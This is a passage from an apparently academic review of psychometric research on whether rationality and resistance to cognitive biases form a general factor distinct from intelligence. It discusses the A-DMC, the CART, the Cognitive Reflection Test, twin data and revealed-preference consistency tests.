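His next study is more informative, although it covered only three biases. He made the two versions of each framing problem look less alike, measured overconfidence with reasoning puzzles instead of general knowledge questions, and used more outcome-bias scenarios. Among 104 adults, reliabilities rose to .74, .81 and .85. The correlations were .06 between framing and overconfidence, .08 between overconfidence and outcome bias, and −.10 between framing and outcome bias. With these reliabilities, true correlations of .40 would have appeared as .31 to .33. Chance error in a sample of this size is about .10, so the data are hard to reconcile with correlations as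 strong as those between ability tests, though a weak positive relationship remains possible.

### Seventeen biases in three groups

Seven or eight biases are a small sample of the dozens in the literature. Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues tried to cover the field more evenly in *Dimensions of decision-making* (2019). They collected 119 biases from six published classifications, looked for patterns in how the classifications grouped them, and chose 17 to represent those patterns. They then tested 289 students at an Italian university in two sessions of about an hour each.

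They extracted principal components and kept three, which together explained 32.1% of the variance.

| Group | Errors that went together |
|---|---|
| Mindware gaps | Linda problem, gambler's fallacy, ignoring base rates, judging by resemblance to a stereotype, judging by what comes easily to mind, rating an illness as likelier when it is easier to imagine, exaggerating differences between options seen side by side |
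| Valuation biases | Sunk costs, preferring smaller and sooner rewards, asking more to sell a thing than one would pay for it, treating a lost ticket differently from lost cash; and, in the opposite direction, over-optimism and thinking oneself better than average |
| Anchoring and adjustment | Anchoring, paying more for the same drink from an expensive seller, misreading a return to average performance, framing |

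"Mindware" is Stanovich's term for the knowledge and rules that a person can apply to a problem. A person has a mindware gap when they lack something the problem requires, such as an understanding of probability. This first group is the easiest to explain, because several of its problems require that understanding.

In the second group, people who were more prone to the sunk cost fallacy tended to be less prone to over-optimism, which is the reverse of a positive manifold.

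Ceschi and colleagues used a method that allowed their three components, each a group of biases, to correlate, but found no significant correlations between them. Groups of ability tests do correlate with one another. If the three groups of biases are unrelated, they share no general factor.

The study's weaknesses make these groups provisional. Many of the biases were measured with only one problem or one pair of problems, and Berthet and de Gardelle cite the study as an example in which some scores were not reliable enough. Ceschi and colleagues checked the three groups with a second analysis, but on the same 289 students. The 32.1% of variance explained is also less impressive than it sounds, because the first three components of 17 unrelated tests would explain at least 3/17, or about 18%.

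### What happens when researchers add tasks to the A-DMC

The A-DMC seems to show one factor and the bias tests several. *Individual differences in decision-making* reports a 2022 study by Vincent Berthet, David Autissier and Vincent de Gardelle that gave people both, combining the six A-DMC tasks with four reliable bias tasks. The A-DMC tasks could still reasonably form one overall score, but two factors fitted all ten tasks best, both statistically and conceptually.

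The researchers called the two factors mindware gaps and contaminated mindware. The second term also comes from Stanovich's group, whose chapter *Contaminated Mindware* (2016) in *The Rationality Quotient* defines it as acquired mindware that directly causes irrational actions. Not knowing how to combine probabilities would be a gap, and believing in lucky numbers would be contamination.

The result suggests that the A-DMC's single factor depends partly on its designers' choice of tasks. A general factor could still exist, because two factors can be correlated, as verbal and spatial ability are.

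If rationality had two parts, studies with different tasks should keep finding the same two. Ceschi and colleagues review several that did not. In 1993 Slugoski and colleagues found one factor for judging by what comes to mind and another for judging by resemblance, but Ceschi's analysis put both in a single group. In 2012 Weaver and Stewart separated consistency among a person's answers from accuracy about the world. Ceschi and colleagues describe the two factors found by Teovanovic and colleagues as general departures from the rules and a tendency to shift one's answers towards information received later, as in anchoring and hindsight bias. Berthet's study gives some independent support for grouping anchoring with hindsight bias, since the two correlated .22 and loaded on the same factor.

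Recent work has not settled the matter. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (2022), found some evidence for a weak rationality factor. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* (2026) analysed 21 measures of mood, reasoning and ability, and found four factors that explained 50% of the variance. Cognitive biases, general cognitive ability, and how people revise beliefs given new evidence each formed a separate factor. Avoiding biases and updating beliefs are both central to epistemic rationality, so we would expect a strong rationality factor to include both.

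A narrower study, however, did find a link between performance on different reasoning tasks. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) used a seven-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and separate tasks in which people drew conclusions from uncertain clues, with money at stake. People with higher CRT scores more often made the choice consistent with a standard rule of probability. But CRT scores also correlated .62 with a short intelligence test, so intelligence could explain the link.

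### Consistency within a single bias

A person might be consistent across different measures of one bias even if different biases are unrelated. *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (2024) used three classic tasks to examine the tendency to look for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis. People choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, propose sets of three numbers to discover the rule behind 2, 4, 6, and choose interview questions to find out, for example, whether someone is an extrovert. The results supported a common factor across the three tasks.

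That consistency doesn't seem to extend to other biases. In a sample of 102 students, Berthet found that the interview task correlated −.16 with hindsight bias and −.07 with the sunk-cost effect, although the sunk-cost score was almost entirely measurement error.

People seem to be less consistent in myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own opinion, than in confirmation bias. Stanovich and his colleagues have found that myside bias varies with the topic, so a person who judges arguments about one issue unfairly may be quite fair about another. They have also found that it is barely related to cognitive ability. A plausible explanation for the variation is that people have strong opinions on some topics and not on others. A total score for myside bias would then depend heavily on which topics the test included.

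Berthet and de Gardelle found that researchers had measured individual differences in myside bias only with single-item tasks. Such tasks may give unreliable scores, which would make a person look inconsistent from topic to topic and weaken any correlation with ability. If the inconsistency and weak correlation are real, they are a problem for a general factor of rationality, because judging evidence fairly is as central to rationality as anything the A-DMC measures.

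### Opposite changes with age

Skills that depend on the same thing should tend to rise and fall together over a lifetime. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2012), in *Explaining adult age differences in decision-making competence*, found that scores on the A-DMC's tasks do not. They expected older adults to do worse than younger ones on tasks that draw on fluid intelligence, and at least as well on tasks where experience helps. As they expected, older adults were worse at applying decision rules and better at resisting sunk costs.

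Applying a rule such as "pick the player with the highest average rating" requires a person to hold several numbers in mind at once, whereas people may learn from decades of experience to give up on a bad investment or a dull film despite the money they have already spent. The two tasks thus seem to depend partly on different things, and they correlated only .15 in the Swedish sample of people over 60.

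The age trends are weaker evidence against a general factor than they may appear. The study compared people of different ages at one time, and Parker and colleagues note that such designs can't separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a particular generation. Intelligence shows a similar split. Reasoning with unfamiliar material declines from early adulthood while vocabulary holds up well into old age, yet the two correlate positively and both load on g. Opposite trends show that something other than the general factor affects the tasks, as is true of every ability test.

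### Why the studies disagree

The choice of tasks explains a good deal. Berthet and de Gardelle count only three of the six A-DMC tasks (framing, sunk costs and overconfidence) as measures of the kind of bias that Kahneman and Tversky studied. Applying decision rules, which is central to the A-DMC's factor, isn't one of the three, and neither Teovanovic and colleagues nor Ceschi and colleagues included a similar task. If either team had, the tasks that need careful calculation might have formed a factor around it.

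The number of factors a study can find also depends on how many tasks it uses. Researchers usually want at least three tasks to define each factor, so, as Ceschi and colleagues point out, a battery of seven can support two factors at most. Six tasks are barely enough to distinguish one factor from two. A study with 17 biases was therefore always more likely to find several factors than a study with six tasks.

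Low reliability makes every study harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why some studies find a factor and others don't. If it did, the studies with the least reliable measures would be the ones that find no factor. The adolescent battery's sunk-cost and framing tasks had reliabilities of only .13 and .19 in the larger sample, yet its analysis favoured a single factor. Teovanovic and colleagues had much more reliable measures and rejected a single factor.

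Scoring methods probably matter more. A person's score for applying decision rules is the percentage of correct answers, so anything that helps people on tests, such as attention, patience or quick reading, raises it. A score for anchoring or outcome bias is the difference between two answers, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. Studies that use percentage scores will therefore tend to find a general factor that studies using difference scores tend to miss. Difference scores leave out part of rationality if attention and patience count as part of being rational, and otherwise remove a nuisance.

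Differences in effort can also create a common factor. Rönnlund and colleagues found that people with a fatalistic outlook, who agreed with statements such as "Fate determines much in my life", scored lower on the factor behind the four A-DMC tasks. Fatalism and working memory (the capacity to hold and process information at the same time) together accounted for 51% of the variance in that factor. Participants did the tasks alone at home from written instructions, so some of the shared variance could reflect how hard they tried, as Rönnlund and colleagues expected when they linked fatalism to low motivation.

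Shared format can produce narrower groups in the same way. In Ceschi and colleagues' study, over-optimism grouped with thinking oneself better than average, and both tasks asked people to estimate the chances of unwelcome events. Anchoring grouped with a task about the price of a drink, and both asked people for a number after showing them something that might raise or lower their answer. The tasks in each pair may share a psychological cause, but they would probably correlate somewhat even if they didn't. Parker and Fischhoff varied the format of their tasks to avoid this, which makes their low correlations easier to trust.

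Differences between the samples may also explain part of the gap. The evidence against one factor comes largely from university students, who vary less in ability than the general public does, and a narrower range of ability weakens any correlation that depends on it. The 360 adults in the 2007 study and the participants in the drug abuse project were more varied. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same long and reliable battery to students and to a representative sample, and it can't account for the whole gap, because the correlations in the more varied samples were low too.

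### How the correlations compare with those in IQ batteries

The four cognitive tests in the UK Biobank study correlated with one another at .30 to .41, while the average correlation among the A-DMC tasks is .15. Correcting for unreliability raises the A-DMC average only to about .23, still below the uncorrected correlations among the cognitive tests. The Swedish study allows a comparison within one group of people, since most of its participants also took two cognitive tests, the block test and a memory test. Those two tests correlated at .41, while the average correlation among the four decision tasks was .16.

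Spearman's formula for lengthening a test also shows how such differences affect an overall score. Replacing the reliability with the average correlation between tasks, and the length with the number of tasks, n, gives the expected correlation between total scores on two different sets of n similar tasks. The general factor of intelligence, g, meets this standard because total scores on different sets of mental tests correlate highly.

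| Tests | Average correlation | Expected correlation between two totals of six tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests in UK Biobank | about .35 | .76 |
| A-DMC tasks, Swedes over 60 | .16 | .53 |
| A-DMC tasks at age 30 | .15 | .51 |
| Adolescent battery at age 19 | .13 | .47 |
| Berthet's eight biases | .04 | .20 |

Parker and colleagues report a reliability of .81 for the A-DMC total, which estimates how closely people's totals would agree if they took equivalent versions of the same six tasks. The .51 in the table estimates the agreement if researchers replaced those tasks with six others that were equally good measures of decision-making. The total is therefore a reliable measure of performance on the A-DMC, but it depends too much on the choice of tasks to be more than a mediocre measure of rational decision-making in general.

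Adding tasks would make the total score more dependable. By the same formula, about 18 tasks that correlate .15 on average would match the .76 of six ability tests, and the CART has 20 subtests. Biases that correlate .04 would require nearly 80 tasks, almost twice the 41 biases that Berthet and de Gardelle found any way to measure in individuals. But adding tasks would not strengthen the correlations between them. With correlations of .15, even a perfect measure of the general factor would correlate only about .39 with a typical task, leaving 85% of the variance in its scores unexplained.

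## Is what the tests share anything more than intelligence?

Much of what rationality tests share is intelligence. Total scores on them correlate at about .5 to .7 with scores on ability tests, and skill with numbers accounts for part of the rest. A small part seems to be left over, probably a readiness to question one's first answer. Researchers have found it mainly in puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer.

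### Why Stanovich expects a difference

Stanovich's argument draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 processes are fast, automatic and almost effortless, and produce the "10 cents" that comes to mind in the bat-and-ball problem. Type 2 processes are slow, deliberate and require attention. They can block a Type 1 answer and work out a better one.

In their summary of the account, Burgoyne and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. A person may not notice that the first answer needs checking, or may not be motivated to check it. Someone who does notice may lack the mental capacity to set the first answer aside and keep an alternative in mind long enough to test it. A person with plenty of capacity may still lack the relevant mindware, such as the rule that the chance of two independent events both happening is the product of their separate chances.

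On this view, intelligence tests mainly measure capacity. In a matrix puzzle, for example, the test-taker picks the piece that completes a grid of patterns. Usually no wrong answer springs to mind, and the test-taker knows to think hard. The puzzle therefore measures how well people reason once they start, but not whether they would start without a prompt. The bat-and-ball problem needs very little calculation, so many people who get it wrong may have been able to solve it but never stopped to try.

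The account predicts that rationality and intelligence will correlate, because blocking an answer and replacing it takes capacity. It also predicts that the correlation will be well below 1, because noticing the need to block an answer and knowing the rules matter too. A wide range of results would fit these predictions.

Direct evidence that thinking dispositions matter is modest. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2008 study by West and colleagues in which a composite of thinking dispositions accounted for 3% of the variance in rationality scores after controlling for scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Researchers usually measure dispositions by asking people about themselves, so the true share may be larger.

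Thompson and colleagues found in 2018 that people who scored higher on an intelligence test were more likely to get reasoning problems right with their first, fast answer. Practice may have made the correct method automatic for them. If so, they often have no wrong answer to block, and intelligence affects the step that Stanovich attributes to disposition.

### The CART and a short ability test

Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, found evidence against Stanovich's position in the book that introduced the CART. Stanovich, West and Toplak had compared CART totals with a short ability test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. The two correlated .695. Squaring that figure shows that they share 48% of their variance. (The review also gives the share as "over two thirds", which is the correlation, not its square.)

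The figure is higher than most earlier ones, which Burgoyne and colleagues collect.

| Rationality measure | Ability measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A-DMC total | Matrix puzzles | .61 |
| A-DMC total | Reading comprehension | .50 |
| Stanovich and West's 1998 composite | SAT | .53 |
| CART probability and statistics subtests | Cognitive ability | about .50 |
| CART total | Analogies, antonyms and word checklist | .695 |

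Measurement error lowers all of these figures. The CART total has a reliability of .86. If the short ability test has a reliability of .90, the true correlation would be .695 / √(.86 × .90), or about .79, and the shared variance about 62%. Ritchie also expected a fuller IQ test to raise the correlation, since the short test was almost entirely verbal.

The CART's own figure of about .50 for probability and statistics is well above the .20 to .35 that Stanovich and West had given for such tests. But even if every subtest correlated only .35 with intelligence, the total could still correlate about .7. The correlation between a total of n equally weighted subtests and an intelligence test is:

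n × r / √(n + n(n − 1) × s)

Here r is the average correlation of a subtest with the intelligence test, and s is the average correlation between subtests. With 20 subtests, r = .35 and s = .20, the total score's correlation with the intelligence test is 7 / √96, or .71. The values of r and s are only illustrative, but the reason for the increase is general. Each subtest measures some intelligence and a good deal else. The other things differ from subtest to subtest and largely cancel out in the total, while the intelligence adds up.

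Adding subtests makes a rationality score more reliable but also more like IQ, which is a problem for the idea of a rationality quotient. The part of rationality that IQ tests miss is easier to see in the separate subtests than in the total.

We can use the same reasoning to check for a rationality factor. If the subtests shared only intelligence, and each correlated .35 with it, they would correlate about .12 (.35 × .35) with one another. An average correlation of .20 would mean that they shared something else as well. Ritchie notes that the book reports the correlations between subtests but analyses them with only one brief principal components analysis, so the published analysis does not show whether the CART has a factor distinct from intelligence.

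Ritchie says the book risks the "jangle" fallacy, the assumption that two tests measure different things because they have different names. To rule that out, a new test has to predict something that IQ does not, and Stanovich and colleagues wrote in their preface that they were not concerned with this. But Ritchie does not conclude that the CART is merely an IQ test. The ability test leaves 52% of the variance in CART totals unexplained, and the CART's reliability of .86 means that only 14% of the variance is measurement error. The remaining 38% or so reflects stable differences between people that this ability test did not capture, though a better one would capture some of it.

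### Three rationality tasks and ten ability tests

A total score can't show whether rationality tests share something beyond intelligence, because it mixes what they share with what is specific to each. Burgoyne and colleagues separated the two in a study of 331 people aged 18 to 35, including students at the Georgia Institute of Technology and other people from Atlanta. Only about half had any college education, so the participants probably varied more in ability than the students in most bias studies.

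Participants took three tests of fluid intelligence, three of working memory, and four of attention control, the ability to direct one's attention despite distractions and automatic responses. In one attention test, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen, and the participant must look at the opposite side to identify a letter that appears there for a tenth of a second.

Participants also took four rationality tests. One had seven problems like Linda's. Another had base-rate problems like the one about Dominique, except that participants only had to choose the likelier group. The third was the card task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 4 and 7, and participants choose the two cards that would test the rule. Most people correctly choose the A,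 but many also choose the 4, although nothing on its other side could break the rule. The other correct choice is the 7, because an A on its back would break the rule. On average, participants solved 0.74 of ten such problems.

The fourth test asked participants to estimate probabilities. In one problem, 1% of the population has skin cancer, a test for it is 99.5% accurate, and the question is how likely a patient with a positive result is to have cancer. Participants' score was the distance between their estimate and the correct answer, which is about 67%.

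Participants who did better on the other tests made larger errors on this one. The size of their errors correlated at .32 with their matrix scores. Stanovich and West had found the same pattern in 1998, and flaws in the questions may explain it. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledged that the result could be evidence against an underlying rationality ability, since people who were more rational on three tasks were less rational on the fourth. They left the task out of their factor analysis because it would have made the factor hard to interpret. That was reasonable, but the factor therefore summarises only the tasks that correlated positively with one another.

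The table shows the loadings of the other three tasks, first on a rationality factor alone and then in a bifactor model. That model has a general factor covering all 13 tests and a specific factor covering only the three rationality tasks.

| Task | Rationality factor alone | General factor (bifactor) | Rationality-specific factor (bifactor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda-type problems | .86 | .45 | .73 |
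| Base-rate problems | .57 | .31 | .48 |
| Card task | .33 | .20 | .27 |

The loadings in the first column come from three correlations, by the method used earlier for tests A, B and C. The Linda-type problems correlated .49 with the base-rate problems and .29 with the card task, and the base-rate problems correlated .19 with the card task. Multiplying .49 by .29, dividing by .19 and taking the square root gives .86, the loading for the Linda-type problems. As with tests A, B and C, the loadings are not evidence that one factor is enough.

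The rationality factor correlated .54 with a general factor from the ten ability tests, so the two share 29% of their variance. When Burgoyne and colleagues forced the correlation to be 1, as it would be if the two factors were the same, the model fitted significantly worse. Unreliable tests can't easily explain the gap between .54 and 1, because factors exclude measurement error.

The bifactor model, in which the three tasks still load on a factor of their own after the general factor is accounted for, adds little further support. Its results nearly follow from the .54 correlation between the rationality factor and general intelligence. Given that correlation, the Linda-type problems should load .86 × .54 = .46 on the general factor, and they actually load .45. The other loadings follow in the same way, and the two models fit the data almost equally well.

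Rationality could also have a specific factor and still be part of intelligence. In the IQ battery described earlier, the verbal subtests share a factor beyond g, and so do the memory subtests, yet vocabulary and memory are ordinary parts of an IQ test. On these results, rationality could likewise be one more group of abilities under g, though an unusually separate one. Fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control correlated much more strongly with one another than with rationality. Attention control correlated .85 with fluid intelligence and .79 with working memory, while rationality correlated between .44 and .56 with the three.

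The part of the rationality factor that is separate from intelligence may be narrow. The Linda-type and base-rate problems have almost the same format. In both, people read a description that fits a stereotype and then choose the likelier of two options. Burgoyne and colleagues say that such probability tasks might correlate even without a rationality factor, and that the shared format may have raised the loadings. The card task is a better test of whether the factor is broader, because it involves logic rather than probability. Multiplying the specific loadings gives the card task's correlations with the other tasks after removing general intelligence, which are .27 × .73 = .20 for the Linda-type problems and .27 × .48 = .13 for the base-rate problems. These are small, but they are about two thirds of the original correlations. They may also be underestimates, because hardly anyone solved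 the card problems and so the scores varied little.

When Burgoyne and colleagues held attention control constant, the correlation between working memory and rationality fell from .44 to .10, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between fluid intelligence and rationality fell from .56 to .32. A plausible explanation is that attention control helps people block the first answer that comes to mind. That would count against Stanovich's account, because blocking would then be partly an ability that researchers can measure with attention tests, and not only an inclination. But attention control and fluid intelligence were hard to tell apart, correlating at .93 until the researchers dropped one of the attention tests.

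### Numeracy, open-mindedness and confidence

If the tests share something beyond general intelligence, we should be able to identify it. Erceg and colleagues found a weak rationality factor in two studies. In the first, 253 people did ten bias tasks, and in the second, 210 people did seven. The factor explained 12% of the variance in the tasks in the first study and 22% in the second. Its strongest correlates in both were numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities) and actively open-minded thinking (the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view). Together these explained 61% of the variance in the factor in the first study and 75% in the second.

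This result supports Stanovich's list of ingredients, since actively open-minded thinking is a disposition and numeracy depends partly on learned rules. But it leaves little variance for a separate rationality factor to explain. In the first study, the factor accounted for 12% of the variance in the tasks, and numeracy and open-mindedness left 39% of the factor unexplained, which is about 5% of the variance in the tasks. In the second, the unexplained part is 25% of 22%, also about 5%, and some of that may be intelligence. Numeracy and open-mindedness explained 61% and 75% of the factor jointly, so these figures don't show how much of it was disposition and how much was skill with numbers, which IQ tests often measure too.

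Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, proposed different ingredients. They suggest that people become more confident in an answer as they think about a problem, and give the answer once their confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose two people think of "10 cents" and both feel 85% sure. The one who needs to be only 80% sure gives that answer, while the one who needs to be 95% sure keeps thinking and may find the error. Someone who felt only 60% sure would keep thinking with either threshold.

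The account differs from Stanovich's on one point. Stanovich holds that people differ in how well they detect that an answer needs correcting. Jackson and colleagues propose instead that some people check more than others, whether or not they have made a mistake. They cite research in which people did not differ reliably in how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

To test this, they gave 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Sydney three reasoning tests and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. Each student's average rating was their confidence score. Two other tests measured thresholds. In one, students diagnosed patients with a fictional virus, rated their confidence, and then either treated the patient or ordered a blood test. A student's threshold was the confidence level at which they switched from ordering the blood test to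 treating the patient.

The students also took seven bias and decision tasks, but Jackson and colleagues dropped two, including resistance to sunk costs, because they were unreliable. Reasoning ability, confidence and threshold together explained 56% of the variance in a seven-item version of the CRT and 44% in applying decision rules, but only 5 to 7% in resistance to framing, consistency in risk perception and a preference for risky gambles. With these three held constant, the five tasks no longer correlated with one another. Setting all ten remaining correlations between them to zero did not make the model fit significantly worse.

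Taken at face value, this means the tasks share nothing that could count as a separate rationality factor. But the tasks had little in common even before the adjustment, when the ten correlations between them averaged only .08. The only large one was .43, between the CRT and applying decision rules, both of which require careful calculation. Jackson and colleagues also entered the three predictors together, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning ability alone would have explained the correlations.

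Their findings on confidence give more support to the claim that rationality is distinct from intelligence. Confident students tended to do better on the CRT, because they also tended to be better at reasoning. But among students of equal reasoning ability, the more confident ones did worse on the CRT, on decision rules and on framing. So the least overconfident students were also better at resisting two or three other errors, and IQ tests do not score confidence. Thresholds mattered less. Students with higher thresholds did better on the CRT and took fewer gambles, but thresholds did not predict scores on the other three tasks.

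### A study of twins

The strongest claim that rationality and intelligence are the same comes from a 2025 study of data on 1,570 Australian twins by Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh. The twins had taken the CRT and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and finding patterns in sequences (Dolan, 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*).

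Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half. If identical twins are more alike on a trait than fraternal twins, that suggests genes affect it. Researchers can also compare one twin's score on one test with the other twin's score on another. If one twin's vocabulary predicts the other's CRT score more strongly in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably affect both.

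Bates found that genes strongly influenced both intelligence and CRT scores, and that much of the overlap between the two was genetic. One general factor was enough to account for results on all the tests, and adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the model. Bates described the CRT as a very good short IQ test.

Genes influence CRT scores, but that has no bearing on whether rationality is distinct, because two separate traits can both be heritable. Bates's more important finding is that the extra factor was unnecessary, which shows that the CRT measured almost nothing beyond intelligence in these twins. The CRT had only a few items and was the study's only measure of rationality, and a study with one rationality test can't look for a rationality factor. The result therefore leaves open whether calibrated confidence, resistance to sunk costs and fair judgment of evidence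 have anything in common beyond intelligence.

Other evidence also indicates that the CRT is close to an intelligence test. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, a seven-item CRT correlated .62 with a short intelligence test. That CRT has a reliability of .70, so correcting for its measurement error would raise the correlation to about .74. Correcting for error in the intelligence test as well would raise it further.

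### Is the CRT a mathematics test?

Psychologists have used the CRT in hundreds of studies since Shane Frederick introduced it in 2005, often to measure whether people stop to think. If it measures only mathematical skill, Bates's result is unsurprising and provides little evidence about rationality, but if it measures reflection, the result is a serious problem for Stanovich.

Blacksmith, Behrend and Ruark (2019), in *Assessing the validity of inferences from scores on the cognitive reflection test*, argued that researchers had defined cognitive reflection poorly and had done too few studies of whether the test measures it. They also argued that earlier analyses did not match the dual-process theory behind the idea, which holds that people who reflect resist a tempting wrong answer. An analysis that counts only right and wrong answers can't distinguish people who failed to resist from those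 who resisted but then miscalculated.

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, tested whether the tempting answer, or lure, matters. They gave 252 online workers 24 problems: six from versions of the CRT, six ordinary mathematics problems with a lure, and twelve ordinary problems without one. They had identified the lures in the ordinary problems from earlier data, in which people gave the wrong answer at least ten seconds faster than the right one.

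If the CRT measured a separate ability to reflect, its items should form their own factor. When Attali and Bar-Hillel allowed two factors, one for the CRT and one for mathematics, the factors correlated .90. When the problems were split by whether they had lures, the two factors correlated at least .94. In a second study, of 1,286 people preparing for a graduate admissions test, the CRT and mathematics factors correlated .92. The two-factor models usually fitted significantly better than a one-factor model, but by so little that Attali and Bar-Hillel thought the extra factor unnecessary.

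Participants in the first study also solved a set of reasoning and choice problems of the kind that Kahneman and Tversky made famous. The better each of the 24 items measured mathematical ability, the better it predicted scores on that set, and whether it had a strong lure made no difference. Scores on five CRT items correlated .52 with scores on the set, as did scores on the five best ordinary problems without lures. In the second study the correlations were .54 and .48, a difference that could be due to chance.

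Scores on all the mathematics and CRT items together correlated with scores on the reasoning and choice problems at .57 in the first study and .59 in the second, or about .76 and .81 after correction for unreliability. A good mathematics test would therefore account for more than half of the reliable variance in scores on a mixed set of bias problems. The total score on such a set, like the total CART score, hides differences between the biases.

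Attali and Bar-Hillel argue that all problem-solving requires some reflection, because people must decide whether to check an answer. They quote Louis Thurstone, one of the founders of intelligence testing, who wrote in 1924 that intelligence "is an inhibitory process". If holding back a first impulse is part of intelligence, a test of that ability can't show that rationality is something else, so the dispute on this point is partly about definitions.

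### The adversarial collaboration

The two sides then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on how to run it. Attali and Bar-Hillel, who had concluded that the CRT was a mathematics test, worked with Frederick and Kahneman on *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). The team counted Blacksmith and colleagues among the researchers who attributed the CRT's predictive power to its mathematical content alone.

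They gave 4,407 people an eight-item CRT and an eight-item mathematics test of similar difficulty, with questions from the Graduate Record Exam that had no strong lure. They then compared how well the two tests predicted four things:

- Numeracy, which they measured with simple arithmetic.
- Beliefs, such as accepting evolution, rejecting religion and the paranormal, and not finding meaningless sentences profound.
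- Preferences, such as waiting for a larger reward and taking a gamble when it offers a larger gain.
- Reflection without mathematics, which they measured with eight trick questions that also had tempting wrong answers but needed little or no calculation.

The CRT explained 20% less variance in numeracy than the mathematics test did, but it predicted everything else better, explaining 16% more variance in beliefs, 30% more in preferences and 38% more in non-mathematical reflection. Some of this advantage may have arisen because the mathematics test's eight items measure mathematical ability imperfectly, so the CRT could capture some of the ability they missed. The researchers therefore estimated what a perfectly reliable mathematics test would have predicted, and found that the CRT still improved the predictions.

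They then asked whether reflection could explain the CRT's advantage. In a model that included mathematical ability and non-mathematical reflection, the CRT no longer had any predictive power of its own. Only mathematical ability predicted numeracy, and only reflection predicted beliefs and preferences.

In another test, which did not depend on a statistical model, the researchers told participants which items they had got wrong and let them try again. Participants no longer had to notice their own mistakes, so their new scores should be a purer measure of mathematical skill. The table shows how much the first-attempt and second-chance scores each contributed to predicting the other measures when the researchers used both at once. A weight of 0 means that a score added nothing to the prediction.

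| What the scores predicted | First attempt | After a second chance |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | .11 | .55 |
| Mathematics test | .33 | .47 |
| Beliefs | .21 | .23 |
| Preferences | .28 | .02 |
| Non-mathematical reflection | .48 | .08 |

As predicted, the second chance made the CRT a better measure of mathematics and a worse predictor of preferences and reflection. But it made no overall difference to how well the CRT predicted beliefs, which does not fit the prediction.

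The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. After correction for unreliability, the CRT and the mathematics test correlated .88 in the 2024 study, close to the .90 and .92 that Attali and Bar-Hillel found. A correlation of .88 leaves about 23% of the CRT's reliable variance unexplained by mathematics. Attali and Bar-Hillel had treated a remainder of this size as negligible. The 2024 study, which was larger and covered a wider range of outcomes, showed that it has some predictive value.

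The second-chance results support Stanovich's claim that noticing an error is partly separate from being able to fix it. But participants averaged 2.7 correct answers out of 8 at first and 3.9 after the second chance, so they corrected only 23% of their errors, although they knew which answers were wrong. Some may not have bothered to try again, since the study was online. Still, most errors on the CRT seem to have come from a lack of ability and not from a failure to stop and think, which weakens his case.

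The study also leaves open whether the CRT measures anything distinct from intelligence, because it compared the CRT only with mathematical ability. The trick questions may require verbal reasoning, which an IQ test would measure and a mathematics test would not. The second-chance result makes it less likely that verbal reasoning explains the whole difference. Verbal ability should help people at least as much on a second attempt as on the first, yet the power to predict reflection nearly disappeared. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims depend on correcting for unreliability, and hope a longer reflection test will confirm them.

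Reflection in this sense is also narrower than rationality. The trick questions have the same format as the CRT except for the numbers. Like Grimm and Richter's general factor, the correlation between scores on the two tests (.88 after correction) therefore shows only that people who resist one kind of tempting wrong answer tend to resist others.

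## Is someone who chooses consistently in one setting consistent in others?

People who choose consistently in one experiment tend to make fewer errors in others, but the link is weak, partly because consistency scores are unreliable. Few researchers have compared the same people's consistency in different kinds of choice, such as gambling and sharing.

Most of the tests in the earlier sections have correct answers that the designers fixed in advance. Economists are usually reluctant to tell people what they should want, so their main test of rationality requires only that a person's choices be consistent, meaning that some set of goals could explain all of them.

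### How the consistency test works

When shoppers buy one bundle of goods although they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, they reveal that they strictly prefer the first. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a person's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that they like A at least as much as B, no other choice may reveal that they strictly prefer B to A.

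Suppose that a shopper has 10 to spend on apples and pears each week, and that the prices change between the two weeks.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What the shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears with 2 of the budget left over, so choosing the bundle with more pears reveals a strict preference for it. The choice in week 2 reveals the opposite preference, and no fixed taste can explain both. A shopper who bought 4 apples and 3 pears in week 1, and 3 apples and 4 pears in week 2, would pass the test, because each time the other week's bundle would have cost 11.

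A pass-or-fail result is crude, so researchers usually report the critical cost efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972. It is the largest fraction by which all of a person's budgets can be multiplied without leaving a contradiction in their choices. If the shopper's budgets were cut from 10 to 9, each choice would still reveal a strict preference, because the other bundle costs only 8. At 8, there is no money to spare, and the contradiction disappears. The shopper's index is 8/10, or 0.8, which economists often interpret as wasting 20% of the money. Perfectly consistent choices score 1.

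Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices satisfies GARP, some utility function (a numerical scale of how much a person likes each bundle) would lead to those choices. A person can satisfy GARP even if their goals are foolish or harmful.

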